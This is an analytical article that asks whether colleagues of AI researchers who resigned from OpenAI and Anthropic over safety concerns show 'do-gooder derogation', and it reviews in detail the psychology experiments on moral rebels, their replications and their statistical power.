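# Do-gooder derogation of researchers who leave AI labs on principle

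## What is do-gooder derogation, and which AI researchers left on principle?

Do-gooder derogation means putting someone down for their morally motivated behaviour. Social psychologists have studied it since the 2000s, mostly in university laboratories and with everyday subjects such as vegetarianism. Since 2024, several researchers have quit leading artificial intelligence companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, and said publicly that they left because the work was dangerous or the company was careless with it. Most of their colleagues stayed. If the laboratory findings apply here, those colleagues should be the most inclined to think badly of the researchers who left, and people with no part in the work should be the most inclined to admire them. The findings may not apply, though, and the evidence for some of them is weak.

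Suppose six colleagues go out to dinner and five order steak. The sixth orders lentils and, when asked why, says she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. She has not criticised anyone, but the others start to tease her, and on the way home two of them agree that she is self-righteous. This is do-gooder derogation if they say it because of her moral stand rather than for some other reason, such as her being rude to the waiter.

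In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, the social psychologists Minson and Monin (2011; in print 2012) studied how meat-eaters see vegetarians. They define a do-gooder as anyone who departs from the majority on moral grounds and says so. They deliberately leave open whether the choice really is the moral one. This makes the definition useful for AI resignations, where that question is disputed, because one can ask whether people put a researcher down for leaving without first settling whether the researcher was right to leave.

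A moral rebel is a do-gooder who refuses on principle to do what peers in the same position agree to do. The woman with the lentils is one, since everyone at the table had the same menu. *Holier than me?* (Monin, 2007) gives the example of a neighbour who spends her evenings volunteering at the hospital. She is a do-gooder but hardly a rebel, because nobody asked the rest of the street to volunteer.

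Both terms already appear in that 2007 review, though Monin used "do-gooder derogation" there more narrowly than he did later. He meant trivialization, in which people grant that the deed was good but belittle the person who did it as naive or weak. He listed it beside suspicion (doubting the person's motives) and rejection (simply disliking the person). A year later, *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reported four experiments on moral rebels, and by the time of the vegetarian paper "do-gooder derogation" covered putting down morally motivated people in general. The broad sense suits resignations better because it covers all three reactions. Someone who resents a leaver might call him a fraud or a fool, or just not want him around.

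The central prediction comes from Monin and colleagues. They expected that people who had done a dubious task before judging a rebel ("actors") would dislike the rebel, and that people who had not done the task ("observers") would prefer the rebel to somebody who went along. They reported roughly these results.

Do-gooder derogation refers to a difference between two groups who judge the same refusal and differ only in what they did earlier, not to a general dislike of the virtuous. Unkind remarks about a researcher who quit are therefore not much evidence of it alone. Stronger evidence would show that people who did the same work were harsher than people who did not. The rebel does not have to accuse anybody. On Monin's account, it is enough that people who went along expect the rebel to look down on them, which he calls anticipated moral reproach.

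### From the psychology laboratory to the AI lab

Researchers who quit an AI company look much like the rebel in these experiments. They had the same job as the people who stayed and had seen roughly the same internal evidence, but they made the opposite choice. Monin notes from older work on social comparison that people who outdo us bother us more when they resemble us. We can dismiss people unlike us as irrelevant. Engineers at OpenAI can discount a philosopher who condemns the company because the philosopher has never trained a model, but they can't discount a former teammate for that reason.

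Researchers who leave AI labs and those who stay may agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, complained that researchers inside the labs see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

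The differences are large, though, and the most obvious is money. Students in a psychology experiment give up little by refusing, while lab employees hold equity (shares or rights to shares) that normally becomes theirs to keep only after they have worked for a set time. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Sums like these give employees who stay more to justify to themselves, which should strengthen the effect. They also give those employees a reason, unrelated to feeling judged, to be annoyed with anyone who alarms investors.

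The audience also differs. Participants in an experiment give their opinion of the rebel to a researcher, while employees who comment on a colleague's resignation do so under their own names, in front of their managers, the press and possible future employers. Employees may therefore keep quiet about their anger, or post a tribute when they feel indifferent.

People also disagree about whether leaving does any good. Nobody is worse off when a student declines to take part in a racist task, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is replaced, possibly by someone less worried. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff reason this way about the whole company, believing that no rival will act as responsibly and so they had better get there first. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, applies the argument to individuals, saying that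 AI companies need worried researchers on the inside to raise the issue. But Coxon argued in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. If he is right, good people on the inside may not be able to prevent it. Still, someone who stays can sincerely think that a leaver made a mistake, and say so, without feeling reproached.

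The experiments differ from the situation at AI labs in two other ways. First, the rebel in the experiments refuses at the outset, whereas a leaver has usually done the work for years before refusing to continue. Stayers can easily point this out in reply, though it might also soften the reproach, since the leaver shares the blame. Second, some stayers have objected while continuing to work. In July 2026, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. The experiments sort people into rebels and compliers, so they don't account for employees who signed and stayed.

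### The researchers who left

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on how to control future AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing in a post that safety at the company had “taken a backseat to shiny products”. The post reached 6 million views, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same kind of research, so his resignation was a judgement on OpenAI rather than on AI labs in general.

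Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He also refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. He expected to lose his vested equity by refusing, which made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such equity back.

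Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years. He said he was terrified by the pace of AI development and called the race towards artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 and explained why in a New York Times essay. Her main objection was to advertising in ChatGPT, so not everyone who leaves on principle does so mainly over the risk of extinction. Axios notes that researchers have also left Google over safety, though after years of work and presumably with their stock vested.

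Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in the same month as Hitzig left OpenAI. He had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He had studied why chatbots flatter their users and had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a public letter that included a good deal of poetry, he warned of a world "in peril", and the announcement reached about 1 million views by paddo's count. His case is the least clear-cut test of the theory among these, because the letter was so cryptic that colleagues may well have wondered what it accused them of, if anything.

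The largest case by far is Coxon's. He announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Unlike Leike and Sharma, Coxon had worked on building the models rather than on safety research.

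He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were “racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives”. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. In his view, staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilization, while staff at Anthropic understood it well and raced anyway. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what the models can do. He also asked those staying at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because “it's happening anyway” or use the moment to call for different conditions.

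That appeal complicates the psychology because Coxon more or less reproached the people who stayed. Anger at an open accusation differs from resentment of a silent example, where people only imagine the reproach.

He was more measured than the headlines. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under but, as Stanciuc points out, he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what the race would force it to do later. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, so his departure, unlike Leike's, could not be taken as a preference for one employer over another.

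MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is almost certainly a count of views, and one person can account for several. Axios reported 115 million views on 9 September, the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) more than 150 million on the 10th, and paddo 169 million on the 13th. The last count is 28 times Leike's figure.

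Coxon gave up Anthropic stock by leaving. Employees must stay six months before their stock vests, and he told Axios that he left two months short of that, so he took none. He said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, which gives him a stake in Anthropic's chief rival, although he attacked OpenAI at least as hard as Anthropic.

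Sources disagree about how long Coxon was at Anthropic. He told Axios four months. Unnamed critics say six weeks, according to paddo, who also repeats a report from the news site Daily Caller that Coxon joined in July 2026, which would mean five to ten weeks. Four months is the better-supported figure, because Coxon gave it on the record and Anthropic could easily have contradicted it. It also fits the vesting rule, although his account of the rule comes from the same interview. On any of these figures, he was new to the company and had spent most of his three years at OpenAI. Colleagues at Anthropic could fairly say that he had done the same job as they had but had not known the company for long.

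### Three audiences

The theory predicts different reactions to a resignation from people in different positions. Employees who stayed are the actors, and they should be the most likely to show do-gooder derogation, if anyone does. They include staff at a rival company who do the same work, so a researcher at OpenAI counts as a stayer with respect to Coxon even if the two never met.

Industry figures and commentators are harder to classify. A chief executive or investor who has staked money and reputation on AI is partly in the actor's position, while an academic or journalist who writes about it may have nothing to defend, so the prediction depends on who is speaking. It would be a mistake to count this group together with employees, because an investor's hostility may come more from having money at stake than from feeling judged.

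The wider public, which must account for most of the views on Coxon's thread, comes closest to the observers and so ought to admire the leaver. But the meat-eaters in Minson and Monin's studies had only kept up an ordinary habit, and the thought of a vegetarian's judgement still made them less generous. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day is in a fairly similar position, and may not feel like a mere observer when a researcher says that the companies behind it are gambling with people's lives.

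## What did the experiments on moral rebels find?

In the first three of the four experiments in their 2008 paper, Monin and colleagues had actors and observers judge either a rebel or an obedient person. The theory predicts an interaction, meaning that the gap between ratings of the rebel and the obedient person differs between actors and observers. This interaction appeared in all three experiments. The results were less consistent for the two simpler claims that people tend to take away, that actors dislike rebels and that observers prefer them.

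### A speech against one's own views

Study 1 used a standard method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. The experimenter asks participants to give a speech for a position they oppose but doesn't force them, so those who agree can't easily tell themselves they had no choice. In Study 1, participants called "actors" gave such a speech, while those called "observers" did not. Everyone then rated another participant, who had either gone along with the request or refused on principle.

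Seventy people took part. The experimenters dropped ten who had become suspicious, leaving 60, or about 15 in each of the four groups. The average ratings below come from Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a review of the paper's statistics. Higher ratings are more favourable.

| | Rating of the rebel | Rating of the obedient person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actors | −0.50 | 0.59 |
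| Observers | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The review prints the actors' rating of the rebel as 0.50, which is almost certainly a misprint for −0.50. A rating of 0.50 would be only 0.09 below the obedient person's, far too small a gap to produce the reported effect size d of 1.19 (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual ratings). A rating of −0.50 gives a d of about 1.1. The interaction is even stronger evidence, with a reported test statistic F of 11.00. Given four groups of 15 and the printed standard deviations, F should be about 11.1 if the rating is −0.50 and about 2.5 if it is 0.50.

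In this study, actors preferred the obedient person, t(56) = 2.46, p = .02, and observers preferred the rebel, t(56) = 2.22, p = .03, d = 0.72, as the theory predicts. Both of these simpler comparisons were significant. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, is below .05.

Most of the reversal came from lower ratings of the rebel. Actors rated the rebel 1.40 points lower than observers did, and the obedient person 0.52 points higher. The second difference could easily be chance in groups this small. If it is real, it suggests that part of the reversal came from actors warming to someone in the same position as themselves, rather than from derogating the rebel.

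### The burglary line-up

In Study 2, the experimenters replaced the speech with a detective task. Participants imagined that a burglary had just happened and chose the most likely culprit from three suspects. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes the materials from Study 4, which used the same task. Two photographs showed white men, and the third showed a Black man, Steven Jones, described as having a criminal record and no alibi. The experimenters designed the descriptions to make Jones the obvious choice.

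Participants explained their choice on a form, then saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant. The obedient person had named Jones. The rebel had written, "I refuse to make a choice here", and then called it offensive to make a Black man the obvious suspect. Observers in Study 2 saw the other person's form and rated its author before doing the task themselves.

People who give a speech against their own beliefs know that they are doing it. The line-up looks like a puzzle with a right answer, so some participants may have seen nothing wrong with it until they read that a fellow participant found it racist. The rebel doesn't mention the reader but condemns what the reader has just done, which is a more pointed reproach than ordering a vegetarian meal.

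The experimenters analysed data from 49 of the 56 participants, about 12 per group, after excluding some people, including those who had picked a white suspect. The interaction was significant, F(1, 45) = 4.38, p = .04. Actors gave the rebel an average of −0.67 and the obedient person 0.50. This comparison matters most for do-gooder derogation, but the difference was not significant, t(45) = 1.68, p = .10, d = 0.71. Observers gave the rebel 0.98 and the obedient person 0.12, also not a significant difference, t(45) = 1.27, p = .21, d = 0.53.

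The paper's abstract nevertheless says, without qualification, that participants who did the racist task disliked the rebel. A d of 0.71 would be a substantial effect if real, but 12 people per group are too few to distinguish it from noise. Study 2 supports the narrower claim that doing the task changed how people saw the rebel relative to the obedient person.

Study 3 repeated the line-up with 132 men. The experimenters told them that the person they were rating was a white man. After exclusions, 117 remained, or about 29 per group. This time actors rated the rebel significantly lower than the obedient person, 0.53 against 1.63, t(113) = 2.33, p = .02, d = 0.61. The interaction was also significant, F(1, 113) = 5.58, p = .02. Observers again showed no significant preference, t(113) = 0.98, p = .33, d = 0.27, although the size of the interaction implies that they leaned towards the rebel.

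Actors significantly preferred the obedient person in two of these three studies, while observers significantly preferred the rebel in only one. Minson and Monin later summarised the line-up work as showing that observers preferred the peer who refused, which overstates the results. The prediction that outsiders will admire someone who leaves on principle therefore rests mostly on about 30 observers in Study 1.

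Actors also disagreed about the rebel more than the averages show. In Study 3, the standard deviation of their ratings was 2.27 for the rebel and 1.15 for the obedient person. Actors in the first two studies were also more divided about the rebel than about the obedient person, but observers weren't. An average of 0.53 with a spread that wide means many actors thought well of the rebel while others thought very badly of him. Doing the task may turn some people sharply against a rebel and leave others unaffected, rather than making everyone like him slightly less.

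In Study 3, the experimenters excluded 13 people for picking a white suspect. Observers no longer did the task, so all 13 must have been actors, roughly one actor in five. They are plausibly the people who would have sympathized most with the rebel, and the experimenters excluded no matching observers. This could explain some of the gap between actors and observers, and the study's larger sample doesn't correct for it. Replication Index says that having observers do the task afterwards, as in Study 2, served no purpose, but that step let the experimenters remove observers who would have picked a white suspect.

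The same review finds the p-values from the first three studies suspiciously close together, which could happen if researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that worked. Its test for this gives p = .049, which is only just significant, so the result is a reason for caution but does not establish misconduct.

### Did actors expect the rebel to reject them?

Study 3 also tested whether actors disliked the rebel because they expected the rebel to dislike them. After rating the other person, participants answered further questions, including about how that person would see them. The experimenters then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a third factor statistically accounts for the link between two others. Monin and colleagues concluded that expecting to be disliked mediated the rejection.

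This is weaker evidence that expected rejection causes the dislike than it may sound. The experimenters varied who did the task, but they measured expected rejection rather than varying it, and they did so after participants had given their ratings. People who have just rated a stranger poorly may well assume that the stranger would dislike them too. In that case, the dislike would produce the expectation, and the analysis could give much the same result.

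People can also expect to be disliked without expecting to be thought immoral. An actor might suppose that the rebel would find him dull or too eager to please. Minson and Monin acknowledged that the 2008 studies had not measured anticipated moral reproach, which was one reason they went on to study reactions to vegetarians.

### Does feeling good about oneself help?

Study 4 investigated the cause in a different way. If actors put the rebel down to protect their self-image, strengthening that self-image first should reduce their need to do so. Psychologists often try to do this with self-affirmation, in which people describe a trait or value they are proud of.

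Everyone in Study 4 did the line-up task first. One group then rated an obedient person and two groups rated a rebel. Before seeing the rebel's form, one of the two rebel groups wrote about a recent experience in which they had shown a quality important to them and felt good about themselves. The other two groups listed what they had eaten recently. Bressan (2019) reports in *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* that participants spent eight minutes on this essay in the laboratory and wrote a median of 112 words, and that the person they went on to judge was supposedly a fellow student of their own age.

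Participants rated how much they would like to work with the other person on a project, how much they would like them as a friend, and how much they respected them. Reinhart explains that the psychologists averaged the three answers into one score. The score therefore combines liking and respect, though someone could respect a rebel without wanting him as a friend.

The results were the strongest in the paper. The three groups differed overall, F(2, 64) = 10.17, p = .0001. Participants who had listed food rated the rebel well below the obedient person, t(48) = 3.24, p = .001, d = 0.96. Those who had written the essay rated the rebel far more favourably than the food group did, t(48) = 4.39, d = 1.30. On these figures, self-affirmation removed the dislike. The exact group sizes are uncertain. Replication Index lists 52 men and 27 women, with 19 people judging an obedient person and 29 judging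 a rebel, but these numbers don't match the degrees of freedom in its tests (the figures in brackets, which depend on how many people the analysis included).

Study 4 needed a fourth group that wrote the essay and then rated an obedient person. Spending eight minutes writing about their own good qualities might make people kinder to any stranger, obedient or not, which would raise the rebel's score without relieving any threat. The study also had no observers, so it can't confirm that the dislike depends on having done the task. Two later attempts to repeat findings from Monin and colleagues failed, so the large effects here need particular caution.

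### Meat-eaters and vegetarians

Minson and Monin wanted to avoid some of these weaknesses. The rebels in the 2008 experiments were invented, and the tasks were already uncomfortable, so it was unclear whether the rebel made actors uneasy or just reminded them of unease they already felt. Minson and Monin studied reactions to vegetarians instead, because vegetarians are real and most people have eaten meat since childhood without much guilt. Any resentment should then come more from the thought of being judged than from guilt about something they had just done.

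In the first study, a one-page survey, 47 meat-eating undergraduates rated their own morality and that of vegetarians and non-vegetarians on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), then guessed how vegetarians would answer. The students rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than non-vegetarians, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. They gave themselves an average of 1.60 and thought that a vegetarian who saw what they ate would give them −0.47.

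The students then wrote three words they associated with vegetarians. Forty-seven percent gave at least one negative word. A few of these words were about looking unhealthy ("pale", "malnourished"), but most were about character, and many described someone who judges others ("preachy", "self-righteous", "judgmental", "arrogant"). The rest of the students gave only neutral or positive words. The full list also includes "brave", "caring" and "dedicated".

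Five judges who didn't know the hypothesis scored how positive or negative each word was. Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior to non-vegetarians wrote more negative words (r = −.52, p < .001). The correlation was −.41 (p < .005) when students rated how superior vegetarians would feel to them personally. These correlations are strong for social psychology, but we can't tell from them whether the expectation or the dislike came first, because someone who already finds vegetarians annoying will probably also assume they are smug.

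The 47 percent figure may also be somewhat high. Every student had answered the questions about how vegetarians would judge them before writing the three words, so being judged was already on their minds. The second study tested whether that order matters.

In one experiment, 255 meat-eating undergraduates answered the same kinds of questions in one of two randomly assigned orders. One group considered how vegetarians would see their morality, then rated vegetarians on traits such as kind or mean, humble or conceited, and weak or strong. The other group rated vegetarians first. Neither group received any new information about vegetarians. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were worse, students who had already thought about being judged rated vegetarians 3.79 on average, compared with 3.62 for the others, t(253) = 2.58, p < .02.

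This is the best evidence in either paper that imagined reproach can cause derogation, because the researchers varied how much students were thinking about the reproach instead of only measuring it. But the effect is small. The two averages differ by 0.17 of a point (a d of about 0.3), and both fall on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint. Minson and Monin describe the reaction as a puzzling ambivalence rather than outright negativity. They also cite preliminary data from 2003 in which people rated vegetarians lower than meat-eaters on potency (roughly, strength) but higher on goodness.

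A follow-up tested whether the fear of judgement was justified. It included 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians. The meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians actually rated it at −0.33. Vegetarians did look down on meat-eaters somewhat, but much less than meat-eaters expected.

At the end of the second study, students who had thought about being judged before rating vegetarians were slightly less supportive of eating meat than the other group, averaging 4.92 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale. The difference was not significant (p < .10) until the researchers controlled for how harshly each student had rated vegetarians. A further 37 students, who weren't asked to imagine any judgement, averaged 4.85. Minson and Monin hadn't predicted this result. They suggest that students who had already put vegetarians down felt less need to defend meat,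 while those who hadn't yet had the chance defended it harder, but they call this explanation speculative. If it is right, someone who stays at an AI lab and disparages a colleague for leaving on principle might still be taking in that colleague's argument.

Everyone in the vegetarian studies ate meat, so there were no uninvolved observers to compare them with. The studies provide evidence on whether expecting reproach makes people harsher, but they don't replace the earlier studies on whether people who took part in the behavior are harsher than people who didn't.

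### Strangers on paper

Participants in the 2008 line-up studies never met the rebel. They read a form the rebel had supposedly filled in, and the refusal on it was nearly all they knew about that person. A researcher who resigns from an AI company has colleagues who know whether he was good at his job, whether he helped them when they were stuck and whether he had been complaining for months. One principled act could matter much less to people who know all this, or it could matter more if Monin is right that people who outdo us are most threatening when they are similar to us. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they never compared reactions to a stranger with reactions to a friend.

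The stakes were also tiny, and neither paper varied how much the rebel gave up by refusing. If a researcher gives up stock by leaving, colleagues might find it harder to doubt his sincerity, or the comparison might bother them more because they kept theirs.

Participants gave their ratings minutes after the task, so the studies didn't measure whether the dislike lasts until the next day. It might fade once participants no longer feel hurt. In a workplace, it might also grow as colleagues discuss the resignation and settle on a shared story about why the researcher really left. Participants had no such conversations, and they didn't have to take over the rebel's work or explain his departure to a manager. They could say they wouldn't want to work with him on a project, but they had no chance to exclude him from one or to defend him.

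Finally, the experimenters decided which participants would do the task before judging the rebel, whereas people at AI companies chose to join and stay. Many of those who stay presumably thought the work was worth doing long before any colleague quit over it. If they judge a leaver more harshly than outsiders do, some of that difference may come from views they already held.

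## Have the experiments been replicated?

The experiments have been only partly replicated. The one direct replication counts as a failure, but it was too small to show whether people who went along with a dubious task dislike a rebel. Like the study it repeated, it had no observers, so it couldn't test whether they react differently from people who did the task.

### One failure counted twice

The FORRT atlas, an online catalogue of replication attempts, lists two replications of Monin and colleagues' 2008 paper and marks both as failed. One comes from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists who repeated 100 studies from three leading journals and published the results in 2015. The other comes from a graduate methods class at Stanford. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) analysed 176 replications from that class in *Eleven years of student replication projects* and judged 49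 percent successful.

The two entries are almost certainly the same experiment. Boyce and colleagues mention that four of the class projects were also included in the Collaboration's results. Taylor Holubar, who repeated the moral rebel study for the Collaboration, was at Stanford, and FORRT's entry on *Eleven years of student replication projects* lists the moral rebel paper among those the students tried to replicate. So the direct evidence against the 2008 findings is probably a single failed replication with 75 people.

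The Collaboration planned to repeat the last study in each paper, so Holubar repeated Study 4, in which everyone does the burglary line-up before rating someone else. Holubar recruited 117 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people to do small tasks, and excluded 36 percent of them, compared with about 15 percent in the original study, if its published totals are right. According to Reinhart, 20 of the remaining 75 rated an obedient person, 28 rated a rebel, and 27 rated a rebel after writing about a value they were proud of.

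The three groups did not differ significantly, F(2, 72) = 1.97, p = .147, so the Collaboration recorded the replication as a failure. The class's raters gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the F test only shows whether the three averages differ at all. It doesn't separately test whether actors dislike rebels and whether self-affirmation prevents that dislike.

The relevant comparison for do-gooder derogation is between people who rated an obedient person and people who rated a rebel without any self-affirmation. Replication Index gives averages of 0.98 for the obedient person and 0.27 for the rebel, t(48) = 1.69, p = .097. The difference is 0.71 and the standard deviations average about 1.48, so d is about 0.48. That is half the original 0.96, but not far below the 0.61 in Study 3, which had the largest sample in the 2008 paper.

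With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.1, so the replication is compatible with both no effect and the full original effect. Boyce and colleagues use p-original, the probability of a gap at least this large between an original result and its replication if both studies were estimating the same effect. Here it is about .26, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

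### Monin's objections

Monin replied that nobody had consulted him and that he had never approved the design, although he and Holubar were both at Stanford and could easily have talked. He objected to the description of the methods as "virtually identical to the original" because the study had moved from a laboratory to the internet. His most specific complaint was that a short online question had replaced an eight-minute handwritten essay.

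The data support him on the essay. Bressan reports that the median essay in the replication was 29 words long, about a quarter of the length in the original study. People who write only a sentence or two about their good qualities may not feel more secure afterwards, in which case the replication didn't really test whether self-affirmation helps.

However, this objection can't explain why the dislike of the rebel was weaker. The 48 people in that comparison listed what they had eaten, as in the original study, and weren't asked to affirm anything, so the length of the essay couldn't have affected them.

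Bressan also points out that participants were supposed to be judging a peer, but in the replication the median age gap between them and that person was 15 years, and they liked the person less overall. Someone that much older or younger may feel like less of a reproach.

Bressan has a stake in the argument, because the Collaboration also failed to replicate one of Bressan's own findings. Bressan concedes that Monin could not show that the study would have worked without these flaws. The flaws are good reasons to discount the replication somewhat, but they aren't evidence for the original claim.

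### How many participants would be enough?

Power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if the effect is real. When researchers compare two groups of n people each, the t statistic averages about d × √(n/2). With a d of 0.48 and 25 people per group, that is 0.48 × 3.54, or 1.70. With a sample of that size, t has to reach about 2.01 to be significant, so a study with an average result would not be significant. Results vary by chance, so some studies would still reach significance, and the power is about 38 percent. Holubar's study, with groups of 20 and 28, had slightly less power.

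The sample size per group needed for 80 percent power, the usual target, is n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d². The 1.96 is the threshold for significance in a large sample, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to clear it four times out of five. For a d of 0.48, this gives 68 per group, or about 70 after a small correction for using a t-test. Holubar's target for 95 percent power on the three-group test was only 18 per group, because the calculation assumed that the true effects were as large as the very large ones in Study 4.

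| True effect size d | Power with 25 per group | Power with 50 per group | Needed per group for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 (as in Study 4) | 91% | over 99% | 19 |
| 0.61 (as in Study 3) | 56% | 85% | 44 |
| 0.48 (as in the replication) | 38% | 66% | 70 |
| 0.40 | 28% | 51% | 100 |

A study with 50 people per group would have about 51 percent power at a d of 0.4, not the 80 percent that Replication Index suggests, because the expected t is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, almost exactly the threshold for significance. As Replication Index suggests, it would be no surprise if such a study succeeded, but it would be almost as likely to fail, so a second failure would tell us little.

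These figures are for the simpler claim that actors prefer an obedient person to a rebel. Testing whether actors and observers differ takes many more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. If actors prefer the obedient person by 0.48 standard deviations and observers have no preference, 80 percent power requires about 136 people in each of four groups, or roughly 540 in total. It would take fewer if observers preferred the rebel, as they did in Study 1. The largest of the three original studies with observers analysed 117 people.

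### Were the original results too neat?

The suspicion on Replication Index that the original p-values are too close together comes from a test that converts each p-value into a z-score, the result's distance from zero in standard errors. Across independent studies, chance alone should give the z-scores a variance of at least 1.

The six comparisons in the first three studies have a variance of only 0.35. The review gives a p-value of .049 for this, which appears to be an arithmetic error. The correct test multiplies the variance by the number of results minus one, which gives about 1.7, and compares that with the chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value of about .11, which is not significant. Looking up the unmultiplied 0.35 with three degrees of freedom gives the review's .049. The review's figure of .033 for the first two studies seems to have the same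 problem and should be about .15.

Study 4 also weakens the charge. Its two comparisons were well past the threshold for significance, and including them raises the variance to about 1, which is what chance would produce. Monin and colleagues also published three comparisons that weren't significant, out of six in the earlier studies, which is hard to reconcile with massaging every result until it was significant.

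The review makes a stronger criticism by estimating each study's power from its results and comparing that with how often the study's main comparison succeeded. Study 3 had an estimated power of 63 percent, so a team running studies like it should expect the main comparison to fail more than one time in three. Monin and colleagues reported four studies and treated all of them as supporting the theory, including Study 2, where the dislike of the rebel wasn't significant. The review's index is the estimated power minus the amount by which the success rate exceeds it. The index is 26 percent both for Study 3 and for Studies 2 to 4 combined, and the review takes anything below 50 percent as a prediction that a replication will fail.

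Power estimated from a single result is very imprecise, so the 26 percent is only a rough figure. But the published effects would be inflated if studies that worked were more likely to end up in the paper, and such selective reporting needn't involve anything improper.

### How often do findings like this hold up?

A failed replication would not be unusual. The Collaboration reproduced only 36 percent of the 97 significant results it tested. In the Stanford class, social psychology studies had an average success score of 0.36, compared with 0.58 for cognitive psychology. Studies that put different people in each condition also averaged 0.36, as did studies that used a single example of what they were testing. Study 4 belongs in all three groups. It also moved from a laboratory to the internet, a change associated with slightly less success in the class data.

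These features tend to occur together, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate reasons for doubt. Boyce and colleagues also found that studies with larger original effects were more likely to replicate, which counts in Study 4's favour. The median effect was 0.61 in the original studies and 0.28 in the class's replications. The effect for the moral rebels fell by about the same proportion, from 0.96 to 0.48. A real but overestimated effect would shrink like this, but chance might also produce these results if there were no real effect.

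### Sausages and generous children

Other researchers have tested the same idea with different methods. In *The threat of moral refusers for one's self-concept* (2013), Cramwinckel, van Dijk and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants tasted a sausage and then learned that another participant, whom the researchers had invented, had refused to taste it for either a moral or a non-moral reason. Participants disliked the moral refuser more than the non-moral one.

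This comparison improves on the one in the 2008 paper in one way. Both people refused and only their reasons differed, so the result can't be due to warmth towards someone who went along, as the participants had, or to irritation with anyone who won't join in. But every participant had tasted the sausage, so again there were no observers. People who had eaten nothing might have disliked the moral refuser just as much.

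Cramwinckel and colleagues also found that participants who had cleaned their hands beforehand didn't react negatively, either to the refuser or to themselves. They took this as evidence that the dislike protects a person's self-image. This hand-cleaning result deserves more caution than the dislike itself, because the Collaboration's project also failed to replicate a well-known finding that cleanliness makes moral judgements more lenient. Bressan attributes that failure to replication participants giving so many ratings at the top of the scale that no difference could show.

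Cramwinckel's doctoral dissertation, *The social dynamics of morality* (2016), reports that people rated themselves more negatively after exposure to moral vegetarians. This fits Monin's account, since people who think less of themselves because of someone's refusal have something to defend. It would also fit a more hopeful reading, in which people accept the refusal as fair criticism and revise their opinion of themselves.

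Tasimi, Dominguez and Wynn (2015) studied a related reaction in *Do-gooder derogation in children*. Children reliably preferred a generous character to an ungenerous one. The preference shrank considerably when another child had been more generous than they had, but not when an adult had been. Even when outdone by a peer, the children did not come to dislike generosity. The null result with adults suggests that similarity to the more generous person matters, which makes the 15-year age gap in Holubar's replication look more serious.

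The children's study also bears on a rival explanation, that people dislike do-gooders simply because they are unusual. The generous and ungenerous characters' gifts were equally far from the child's own, so if unusualness were the only reason for the dislike, children should have rated both characters lower.

Evidence from economic games is less direct. *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021), a review of the social drawbacks of helping others, covers games in which each player chooses how much to give up for the group. Most punishment falls on players who give too little, but a persistent minority of players pay to fine those who cooperate. This confirms that some people will pay to hurt a generous person. These players may be competing for status or enforcing a norm, though, and giving generously to a shared pot is a less obvious criticism of others than refusing on principle.

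### How much confidence does the effect deserve?

It is more likely than not that people like a peer less for refusing, on moral grounds, to do something they themselves have gone along with. Participants in all four original studies and in the replication tended to do so, and the sausage experiments found something similar with a better comparison. But the true effect is probably much smaller than the original estimates, perhaps a d between 0.3 and 0.5.

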